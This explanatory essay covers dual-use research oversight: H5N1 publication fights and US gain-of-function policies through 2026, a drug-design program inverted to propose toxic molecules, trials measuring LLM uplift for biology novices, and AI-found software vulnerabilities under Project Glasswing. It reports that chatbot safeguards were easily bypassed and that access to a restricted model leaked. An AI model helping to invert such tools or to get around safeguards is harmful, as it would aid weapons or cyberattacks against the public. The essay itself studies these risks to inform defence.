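The board could only advise, but the Dutch government had legal power over Fouchier's paper because European Union rules against the spread of weapons cover knowledge as well as equipment. The government told him he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier at first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest.

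According to Undark, a foreign government considered one of the drafts too dangerous to post or email, so American officials handed the papers to board members in person. That draft was presumably Fouchier's.

The Dutch government granted the export licence in April 2012, after the WHO panel and the American board both supported publication. The export rules exempt basic scientific research, and Erasmus Medical Center argued in court that the exemption should have applied. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the main question, so European researchers still did not know when a paper counts as an export.

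The papers came out in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*. As its title suggests, an NIH committee considered better laboratory precautions for these viruses after two groups had already published how they made them.

### What the experiments were worth

Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in the wild and choose which vaccines to prepare. Kawaoka said his work had shown why countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. The board's majority also thought withholding the results would damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on.

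The six dissenters doubted that the benefits would come soon. Flu viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in a laboratory, and watching for the laboratory changes could distract officials from more important ones. Monitoring was also too slow to detect a highly contagious virus before it spread.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, found a case that supported the first of these points. Virologists had studied a genetic change that crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory, but years later the same change helped a descendant of that virus spread around the world. A laboratory finding may therefore be out of date, or even misleading, by the time it appears in print.

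Lipsitch worried more about accidents than about terrorists. In a 2014 paper with a colleague, he used records of laboratory infections to argue that each such study carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. Suppose, to invent two figures, that each has a one in 500 chance per year of infecting a worker, and that one such infection in ten starts an outbreak nobody can contain. Over ten years, the expected number of pandemics is

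12 × 10 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 0.024

That is a chance of about 2.4%. If the pandemic would kill a million people, the research would have to save 24,000 lives over the decade to offset the risk. If publication attracted another dozen laboratories, the risk would double. This is why the board worried about accidents even though it was reviewing papers rather than laboratories.

Some prominent virologists replied that Lipsitch had misread the infection records and overstated the danger. If the infection rate were a tenth as high, the chance would fall to about 0.24%, and the research would need to save only 2,400 lives. Nobody had a good estimate of how many it would save. The virologist Vincent Racaniello thought this uncertainty was a reason to continue, because scientists can't predict where the next useful result will come from. That is true of most research, but these experiments carried a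 risk of starting a pandemic that most research does not.

### Reviewing a result that already exists

The board itself thought its review came too late. It wrote that scientists and officials should look for possible misuse early in a project, rather than waiting until a manuscript is ready to publish. By the end of 2011 the viruses existed, so a lab worker could catch one whether or not the papers were published. Fouchier had described his results at a conference that September, and editors, referees and officials had read both manuscripts. A ban on publication would have hidden the details from most people, but everyone who followed flu research knew the experiment had worked, and that knowledge alone would encourage others to try.

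The researchers also had far more to lose by then. They could have chosen another project if they had been turned down before starting, but a refusal at the end would have meant losing years of work. The officials who had funded the experiments also had a reason to defend them.

Reviewing proposals in advance avoids these problems but can miss a surprise, as it did with mousepox. Two committees approved that experiment, and no reviewer could have been sure of the result before someone did the work. To catch both foreseeable and unexpected dangers, reviewers need to examine the plan and look again whenever the results differ from what was expected.

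An indifferent solver would leave less time for the second look, because it releases a result as soon as it answers. A question about how to control mice also sounds harmless, so a model trained only to refuse dangerous-sounding questions would probably answer it. Scientist AI's scaffold would be more likely to detect the danger.

### Moving the decision to the funder

The American government issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the flu papers. That policy and every later version have depended mainly on federal funding, much as the NIH's guidelines did after Asilomar.

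| Policy | What it covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy, extended in 2014 | Federally funded work on a list of dangerous microbes and toxins | Funding agencies, later with researchers' own institutions |
| 2014 funding pause | New projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | The White House, with exceptions granted by the NIH |
| 2017 framework | Proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus | The health department, through an anonymous committee |
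| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, and any pathogen that might gain the ability to cause a pandemic | Institutions and funding agencies, with the department reviewing the riskiest work |
| May 2025 order | All "dangerous gain-of-function research" with federal money | The NIH and other agencies, under White House guidance |
| July 2026 policy | The same, with a new definition and review process | Funding agencies, advised by one independent board |

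A "gain of function" experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Virologists use the term for many harmless experiments as well as the few that might start a pandemic, and this broad usage explains much of the later trouble.

The 2014 pause followed several safety lapses at government laboratories that summer. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, the agency sent out a dangerous flu virus by mistake, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found in an NIH storage room. In July, Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a careful comparison of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and a rival statement expressing confidence in existing precautions also drew hundreds of signatures.

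In October the government stopped funding new projects of this kind. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that it also urged researchers with existing projects to stop. Collins later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had since allowed ten of them to continue. Some of the paused projects turned out to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal flu, though he had not proposed to create a new virus.

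The 2017 framework ended the pause and sent risky proposals to a committee whose members were anonymous. By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects, according to press reports at the time. One scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 to study why certain natural changes helped the COVID-19 virus spread. The team planned to use a weakened version of the virus and did not think the study needed special review, but the NIH disagreed. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

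A review this slow effectively bans any research that has to keep up with an epidemic. The committee was anonymous and published little about its reasoning, so other researchers could not learn from its decisions what it would accept. Hellman had the same difficulty with the NSA, which would not tell him which topics to avoid.

### From the 2024 policy to a ban

The government published a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the policy was partly a response to concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, and that the final rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would get little detail about the risky projects.

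Universities had a year to prepare for the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives its starting date as 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later the NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work.

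By July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended and described many as basic science. Even some opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the choice of projects. The 120-day deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it.

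The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making the agent spread more easily and recreating one that is extinct. The ban also covers mirror organisms. A project that might cross the line, but probably won't, goes through several steps:

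1. The researcher states in writing whether the project could produce a banned result.
2. A committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and plan safeguards.
3. An independent national board reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides whether to pay for the project.
5. If the work unexpectedly seems to produce a banned result, the researcher stops at once and reports it within 24 hours.

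The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The fifth step would have applied to the mousepox research, because that step requires researchers to respond to what they find as well as what they planned. The policy only encourages journals to consider reviewing risky papers more strictly.

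Scientists disagree about whether the policy is an improvement. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned it could prevent useful work on infectious diseases. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, as saying that officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". The policy uses the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" to separate dangerous experiments from ordinary ones, and reviewers could disagree about it as easily as members of the biosecurity board did about Fouchier's paper.

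In early December 2026, much of the new system was still not working. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects NIH has flagged stay paused until it issues its own guidance and the national board exists. The board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. A list of regulatory changes kept by Harvard Medical School still showed no NIH guidance on 24 November. Some researchers have been waiting almost a year and a half to learn whether their work is allowed.

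### Horsepox and private money

In 2018 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta in Canada published an experiment that none of these American policies covered. The researchers had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not known to harm people, and the team hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, paid for the work.

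Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980. Evans replied that scientists had long known this was possible. As with the flu papers, the argument came after the experiment. Tonix had announced the result in 2017, and a committee at the journal, *PLOS ONE*, considered the risks before the journal accepted the paper. By then, rejecting it would have hidden the details but not the fact that a small team had succeeded.

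The 2026 policy lists the recreation of extinct agents, so officials could now refuse federal money for a similar project if they thought the result could seriously harm society. They could not use the policy to stop a company that funded its own project. Universities and companies that receive federal life sciences funding must report dangerous projects that others pay for, but those without such funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need further legislation, and it has asked a group of officials to look into one.

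DNA suppliers could also stop a dangerous project, because they can check what customers order and who they are. By July 2027, NIH-funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules. But NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that these rules, too, apply only to federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend them to other buyers. A company like Tonix could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

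### Research that never enters a laboratory

The policy also treats purely computational research differently from laboratory work. It does not prohibit such research, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning it from hazardous projects.

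There are good reasons for this exemption. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and researchers use the same software to develop vaccines. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since officials can inspect a laboratory more easily than they can find a program on a laptop.

But because of the exemption, the government's review comes after the stage where an indifferent solver would contribute most. If a federally funded scientist asked the solver to design a more contagious virus, the policy would apply only when the scientist proposed to make it. By then the design would already exist, as the flu viruses did in 2011, and the scientist could have sent it to anyone. A recipient with private money could make the virus without asking the national board.

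## A drug-design program turned towards poisons, and trials of what AI help is worth

The 2026 American policy on dangerous biological research mostly exempts work done only on a computer. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, had already found out what such work could produce in chemistry. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how people might misuse drug-design software. Its scientists had spent decades using computers to look for treatments, and misuse had never occurred to them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, prepared for the talk by trying to misuse their own program.

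### A changed sign

The program proposes molecules, scores them and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. In simplified form, its usual score is

S = a − t

Here a is how strongly the program expects a molecule to act on its target in the body, and t is how toxic it expects the molecule to be. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it:

S = a + t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one molecule has a = 6 and t = 1, and another has a = 5 and t = 8. The first rule scores them 5 and −3, so the program selects the first molecule. The second rule scores them 7 and 13, so the program selects the second. The predictions are the same under both rules.

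The program ran overnight and, in less than six hours, proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' scoring threshold. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the program predicted that they would be deadlier than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina found the experience surreal because "it wasn't any different from something we had done before."

Few real programs are as close to an indifferent solver as this one. It had a goal of a sort, since it searched for high scores, but its users set that goal and could change it whenever they liked. It had become good at recognising toxic molecules because the company wanted to avoid them, and any improvement in its predictions would have helped users either avoid such molecules or design them. The danger arose at the first of the five stages, when somebody chose the question.

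The decision to stop also came from the researchers, because the program would have continued if they had instructed it to. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow down the list or make any of the molecules.

### What the researchers disclosed

Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors presented the experiment at the conference, published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed White House science officials. They disclosed that the reversal had worked, how long it took and roughly what it produced. They left the details of the method out of the published version, although the journal's reviewers could see them.

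The American biosecurity board had wanted a similar compromise for the bird flu papers in 2011, but the plan failed because health officials in several countries needed the details and nobody had a way to send them. The chemists had an easier choice because readers could understand the warning without the list of molecules. But they acknowledged that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to produce them again.

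Before the commentary appeared, another company with similar software might reasonably have said that it had never considered misuse. Once a leading journal had described the danger, that excuse became much weaker by Douglas's standard of what a reasonable person would foresee.

Ekins and his colleagues recommended restricting access to the software. Developers could check users' credentials and run the software on their own computers, so that users had to request each result. According to Scientific American, Ekins thought that such a service could limit how many molecules a user generated and return only those with low predicted toxicity. The team also suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for science students.

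Ekins's last suggestion would prevent users from changing the sign in the scoring rule. Most drug designers would lose little, because they want safe molecules anyway. But people who study poisons to detect them or treat poisoning would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide who deserved one.

### Predicted molecules and real ones

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that the experiment had not shown that the software could readily help produce a weapon, and thought regulation might be premature until somebody showed this. She said past programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice".

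The company had not made any of the new molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. Some may be impossible to make, or may break down too quickly to hurt anyone. A would-be poisoner would also need materials, equipment and protection from the poison. Many poisons are already known, so 40,000 more candidates might add little to what such a person could do. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought the ease of generating candidates could still speed up weapons development.

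Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued in an earlier book that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is tacit knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, points out that the cult had also tried to make biological weapons that could kill on a large scale, and failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation.

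*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses insiders' accounts to study the cult's difficulties. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained part of the problem at the launch of the report's first edition: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The cult could buy equipment and recruit educated people, but neither guaranteed that experience.

Danzig thought a trained person could rely much more on a recipe in chemistry than in biology. Aum's case is therefore a better argument against worrying about biological designs than against worrying about the chemical ones in the 2022 experiment. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the report suggested that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

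Aum's failure is also limited evidence about whether another group would fail. NTI, a security organisation, describes Aum as a key case partly because there are so few others. Aum's members also had no AI to consult when an experiment went wrong. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how much difference AI help would make.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks they attempted five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks resemble the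 work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the companies' safety filters. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

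The main test was whether a participant could complete the three central tasks of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The uplift ratio was 0.79, where a value below 1 means the AI group did worse. With only nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

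Other measurements favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though that gap could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. After the trial, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times. Plausible values ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI probably gave a modest benefit but may have given none.

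The trial was too small to answer its main question because the work proved harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' opinions fit the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. It may be easier to learn how to handle cells by watching somebody do it than by reading a description. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to find AI less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

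### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Tacit knowledge was only part of the explanation. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a collection and the right method for joining them, which required no manual skill.

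The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. But many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those completed the task.

So the success rate among people who chose the right pieces and method could have been as high as 41%, although only 16% of the whole group finished. An indifferent solver would have told everyone what to choose. If all 77 had followed that advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 32 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three central tasks. Even so, it suggests that the trial measured the mistakes of 2025 models as well as the limits of written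 advice.

### Tasks on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the sets, the researchers could also compare the novices who had AI with experts who didn't, and the novices did better on three.

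The participants used models from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, mainly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The comparison was less rigorous than the laboratory trial because the researchers assigned only some participants at random. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it.

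Answering hard questions is also different from making a workable plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of planning at Amazon with 527 people who had little relevant training. One group planned a hypothetical attack using a new Amazon model before its release, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI, and nobody carried out any part of them.

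The researchers counted uplift as material only if scores rose by at least a tenth of the scale, the rise was unlikely to be due to chance, and both new and revised plans improved. The uplift met this standard for plans involving radioactive material, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear plans. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a further test the uplift had fallen below the threshold.

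The strict standard makes a false alarm less likely, but it could also miss a small real benefit. Experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as a specialist's for 19% of the biology plans made with its help. Good instruction evidently did not improve the plans enough to meet the standard. The experts could only estimate whether a plan would work, so the study also cannot show how much either group would have achieved in practice.

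### How far the models have moved on

Developers have since replaced all the models in the laboratory trial. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might find greater uplift. Until somebody runs one, the upper limit of 2.62 should not be applied to current models.

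AI agents still have trouble deciding which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose correctly. A specialist could supply such a hint, but a novice would seldom know one was needed.

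Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which similarly found that working scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Automation could reduce the need for practical laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA and operate the instruments. The person making the request can have much less practical skill than the experiments require. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the Shanghai work does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for something dangerous.

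Tacit knowledge may also have been a weaker barrier than it seemed, even before AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that vary widely in difficulty. Thousands of high-school students learn basic laboratory techniques every year, and a beginner can do so in days or weeks, but working out why an unfamiliar experiment failed can take years of experience. They warn against treating inexperience as a security measure when many people could learn the easier skills.

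The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. But only about 7% of that group completed the three central tasks, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. Tacit knowledge still seems to reduce the number of people who could succeed. It offers less protection against someone already trained, who might also get more from an AI because they can recognise a bad answer.

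### Checks on the question

Some research systems check whether the user's goal is safe before they start work. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, does this and later checks the hypotheses too. In 2025 Google tested it with 1,200 dangerous goals on 40 topics, written by language models, and reported that it rejected them all.

That result is encouraging for requests that are obviously dangerous. It does not show how often the check would block legitimate research, because a system that refused every request would have got the same score. Legitimate scientists routinely study toxins and viruses, so a fairer test would mix their goals with the dangerous ones.

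SafeScientist, an experimental system from the same year, also monitors the tools it uses and the exchanges between its component agents. Its developers tested it on 240 risky tasks in six scientific fields and reported a 35% improvement in safety over comparable systems, with no loss in research quality. Because the improvement is relative, a user cannot work out from it how often the system still acts unsafely.

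Safeguards in general-purpose chatbots were not much of an obstacle in 2025. Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work. The participants were doing set exercises, and a biology student could reasonably have asked many of the questions. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent misuse mainly through refusals.

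A check on goals also requires a stated goal. The program in the 2022 experiment received a scoring rule, with no explanation of what the user wanted. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences have the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. They are indifferent solvers for a narrow subject, so protection has to come from outside them, as it does from the harm filter around Scientist AI's estimator.

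### Leaving out dangerous data

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous part of its subject. If the model can't answer dangerous questions well, it doesn't need to judge who is asking them. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life but left out the sequences of viruses known to infect people.

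Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is insufficient by itself. They report that other researchers later gave Evo 2 a modest amount of the missing ability. This approach works best while the developer keeps control of the model, and many developers have given up that control. In a survey of biological AI tools cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of those rated as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

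Leaving out the data also affects people with good reasons to want it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for this work. Developers could reduce the loss by keeping a fuller version for approved researchers, but they would again have to decide whom to approve.

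### Checking DNA orders

Companies that sell DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences before filling it. This check comes at the fourth stage, acquiring the means, and works the same way whether the design came from a person, an AI or an old journal.

The check needs regular updates. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software was missing some dangerous sequences, and told suppliers and the software's makers before publishing. By the time the paper came out in 2025, updated programs detected about 97% of the test sequences most likely to be harmful. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in AI design will soon require stronger tools, and they want screening to cover what a sequence does as well as what it resembles.

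For most customers, screening means some paperwork and perhaps a delay if the software flags a harmless order. A company may also dislike showing its designs to somebody else's screening service. SecureDNA, one such service, avoids this by comparing an order with the database without revealing either. A vaccine laboratory is likely to have more trouble than most, because it has legitimate reasons to order sequences that look dangerous. Checking the customer helps in such cases.

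Screening would not catch the molecules in the 2022 experiment, because chemists do not make them from DNA. To stop someone from making one, a company would depend on suppliers of chemicals and equipment, and on officials with the power to inspect them.

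## Software flaws found by AI, and the attempt to restrict access

Unlike a poison, which stays dangerous after people learn of it, a software flaw is no use to an attacker once every user has installed a fix. Knowledge of a flaw is therefore dangerous mainly until then, so it matters who learns of it first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model only to organisations that could repair important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

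### One discovery, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owners don't want, such as reveal private files. Whoever finds the mistake knows where to repair the program and where to attack it. Turning the mistake into a working attack, called an exploit, takes further skill. Defenders write exploits too, because an exploit proves that the mistake is a real vulnerability.

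An indifferent solver would describe a program's flaws just as fully to a thief as to its maintainers, the people who look after the program. Whichever of them asked first would get the head start. How much a head start is worth depends on four lengths of time:

days exposed = (repair + installation) − (head start + building an attack)

Suppose that maintainers need 40 days to repair a flaw, users need another 30 to install the repair, and attackers need 20 to build an exploit. If everyone learns of the flaw on the same day, users are exposed for 50 days. If the maintainers learn of it 40 days before anyone else, that exposure falls to 10 days.

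A longer head start would not help in this example, because attackers can see from the published fix which part of the program was flawed. If AI lets attackers build the exploit in one day, users are exposed for 29 days even with the head start.

### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers try to give maintainers a head start through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair a weakness before telling the public. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) and the dashboard itself describe how the company does this for open-source software, whose code anyone can read:

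1. A Claude model reports a possible flaw, which joins a queue.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the firm judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. The maintainers receive the report in private.
4. They write and release a repair, which users then install.
5. Anthropic publishes the details when the period of secrecy set by its policy ends.

Some reports skip the second step, for example when maintainers ask to see unchecked findings.

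Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are published, anyone can check that they match it. Breit offered physicists something similar in 1940 when he promised that their withheld papers would appear with the original dates.

The procedure assumes that outsiders will not find the flaw during the period of secrecy, but AI has made it more likely that they will. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough idea of its subject, well before the public fix. An attacker can now learn much more from a rumour than Flerov could from the missing physics papers in 1942.

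AI has also shortened the time between a repair and an attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. But the repaired code is public. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

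### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

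One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

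Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. It decided against a general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same level soon, so it wanted defenders to start work at once.

Project Glasswing gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. In October it introduced three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

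Outsiders disagreed about how exceptional the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and found "a step up over previous frontier models". OODA Loop reprinted the evaluation as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic publicity move. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without the details.

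Both may be partly right. Ho (2026) compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a much clearer jump in Mythos’ ability to build exploits than in its ability to find flaws. If so, the restriction mainly withheld the skill that attackers need most, while defenders without access could still look for flaws with other models.

The restriction reportedly soon failed. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), an advisory firm's review, mentions reports of unauthorised access to the model involving an outside supplier. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the supplier or said whether anything the model produced had been exposed, so nobody outside the company could judge how serious the incident was. Approving 50 organisations can give thousands of people access, because every organisation has employees and many have contractors.

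### More reports than repairs

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source software on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, checked or not | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

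VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a lower figure for repairs. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws. By these counts, they had repaired about 4% of the flaws reported to them, compared with 12% on the dashboard.

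*Glasswing* (2026), by the German news site KIberblick, explains most of the difference between the two figures. The 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 counts flaws by their status in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

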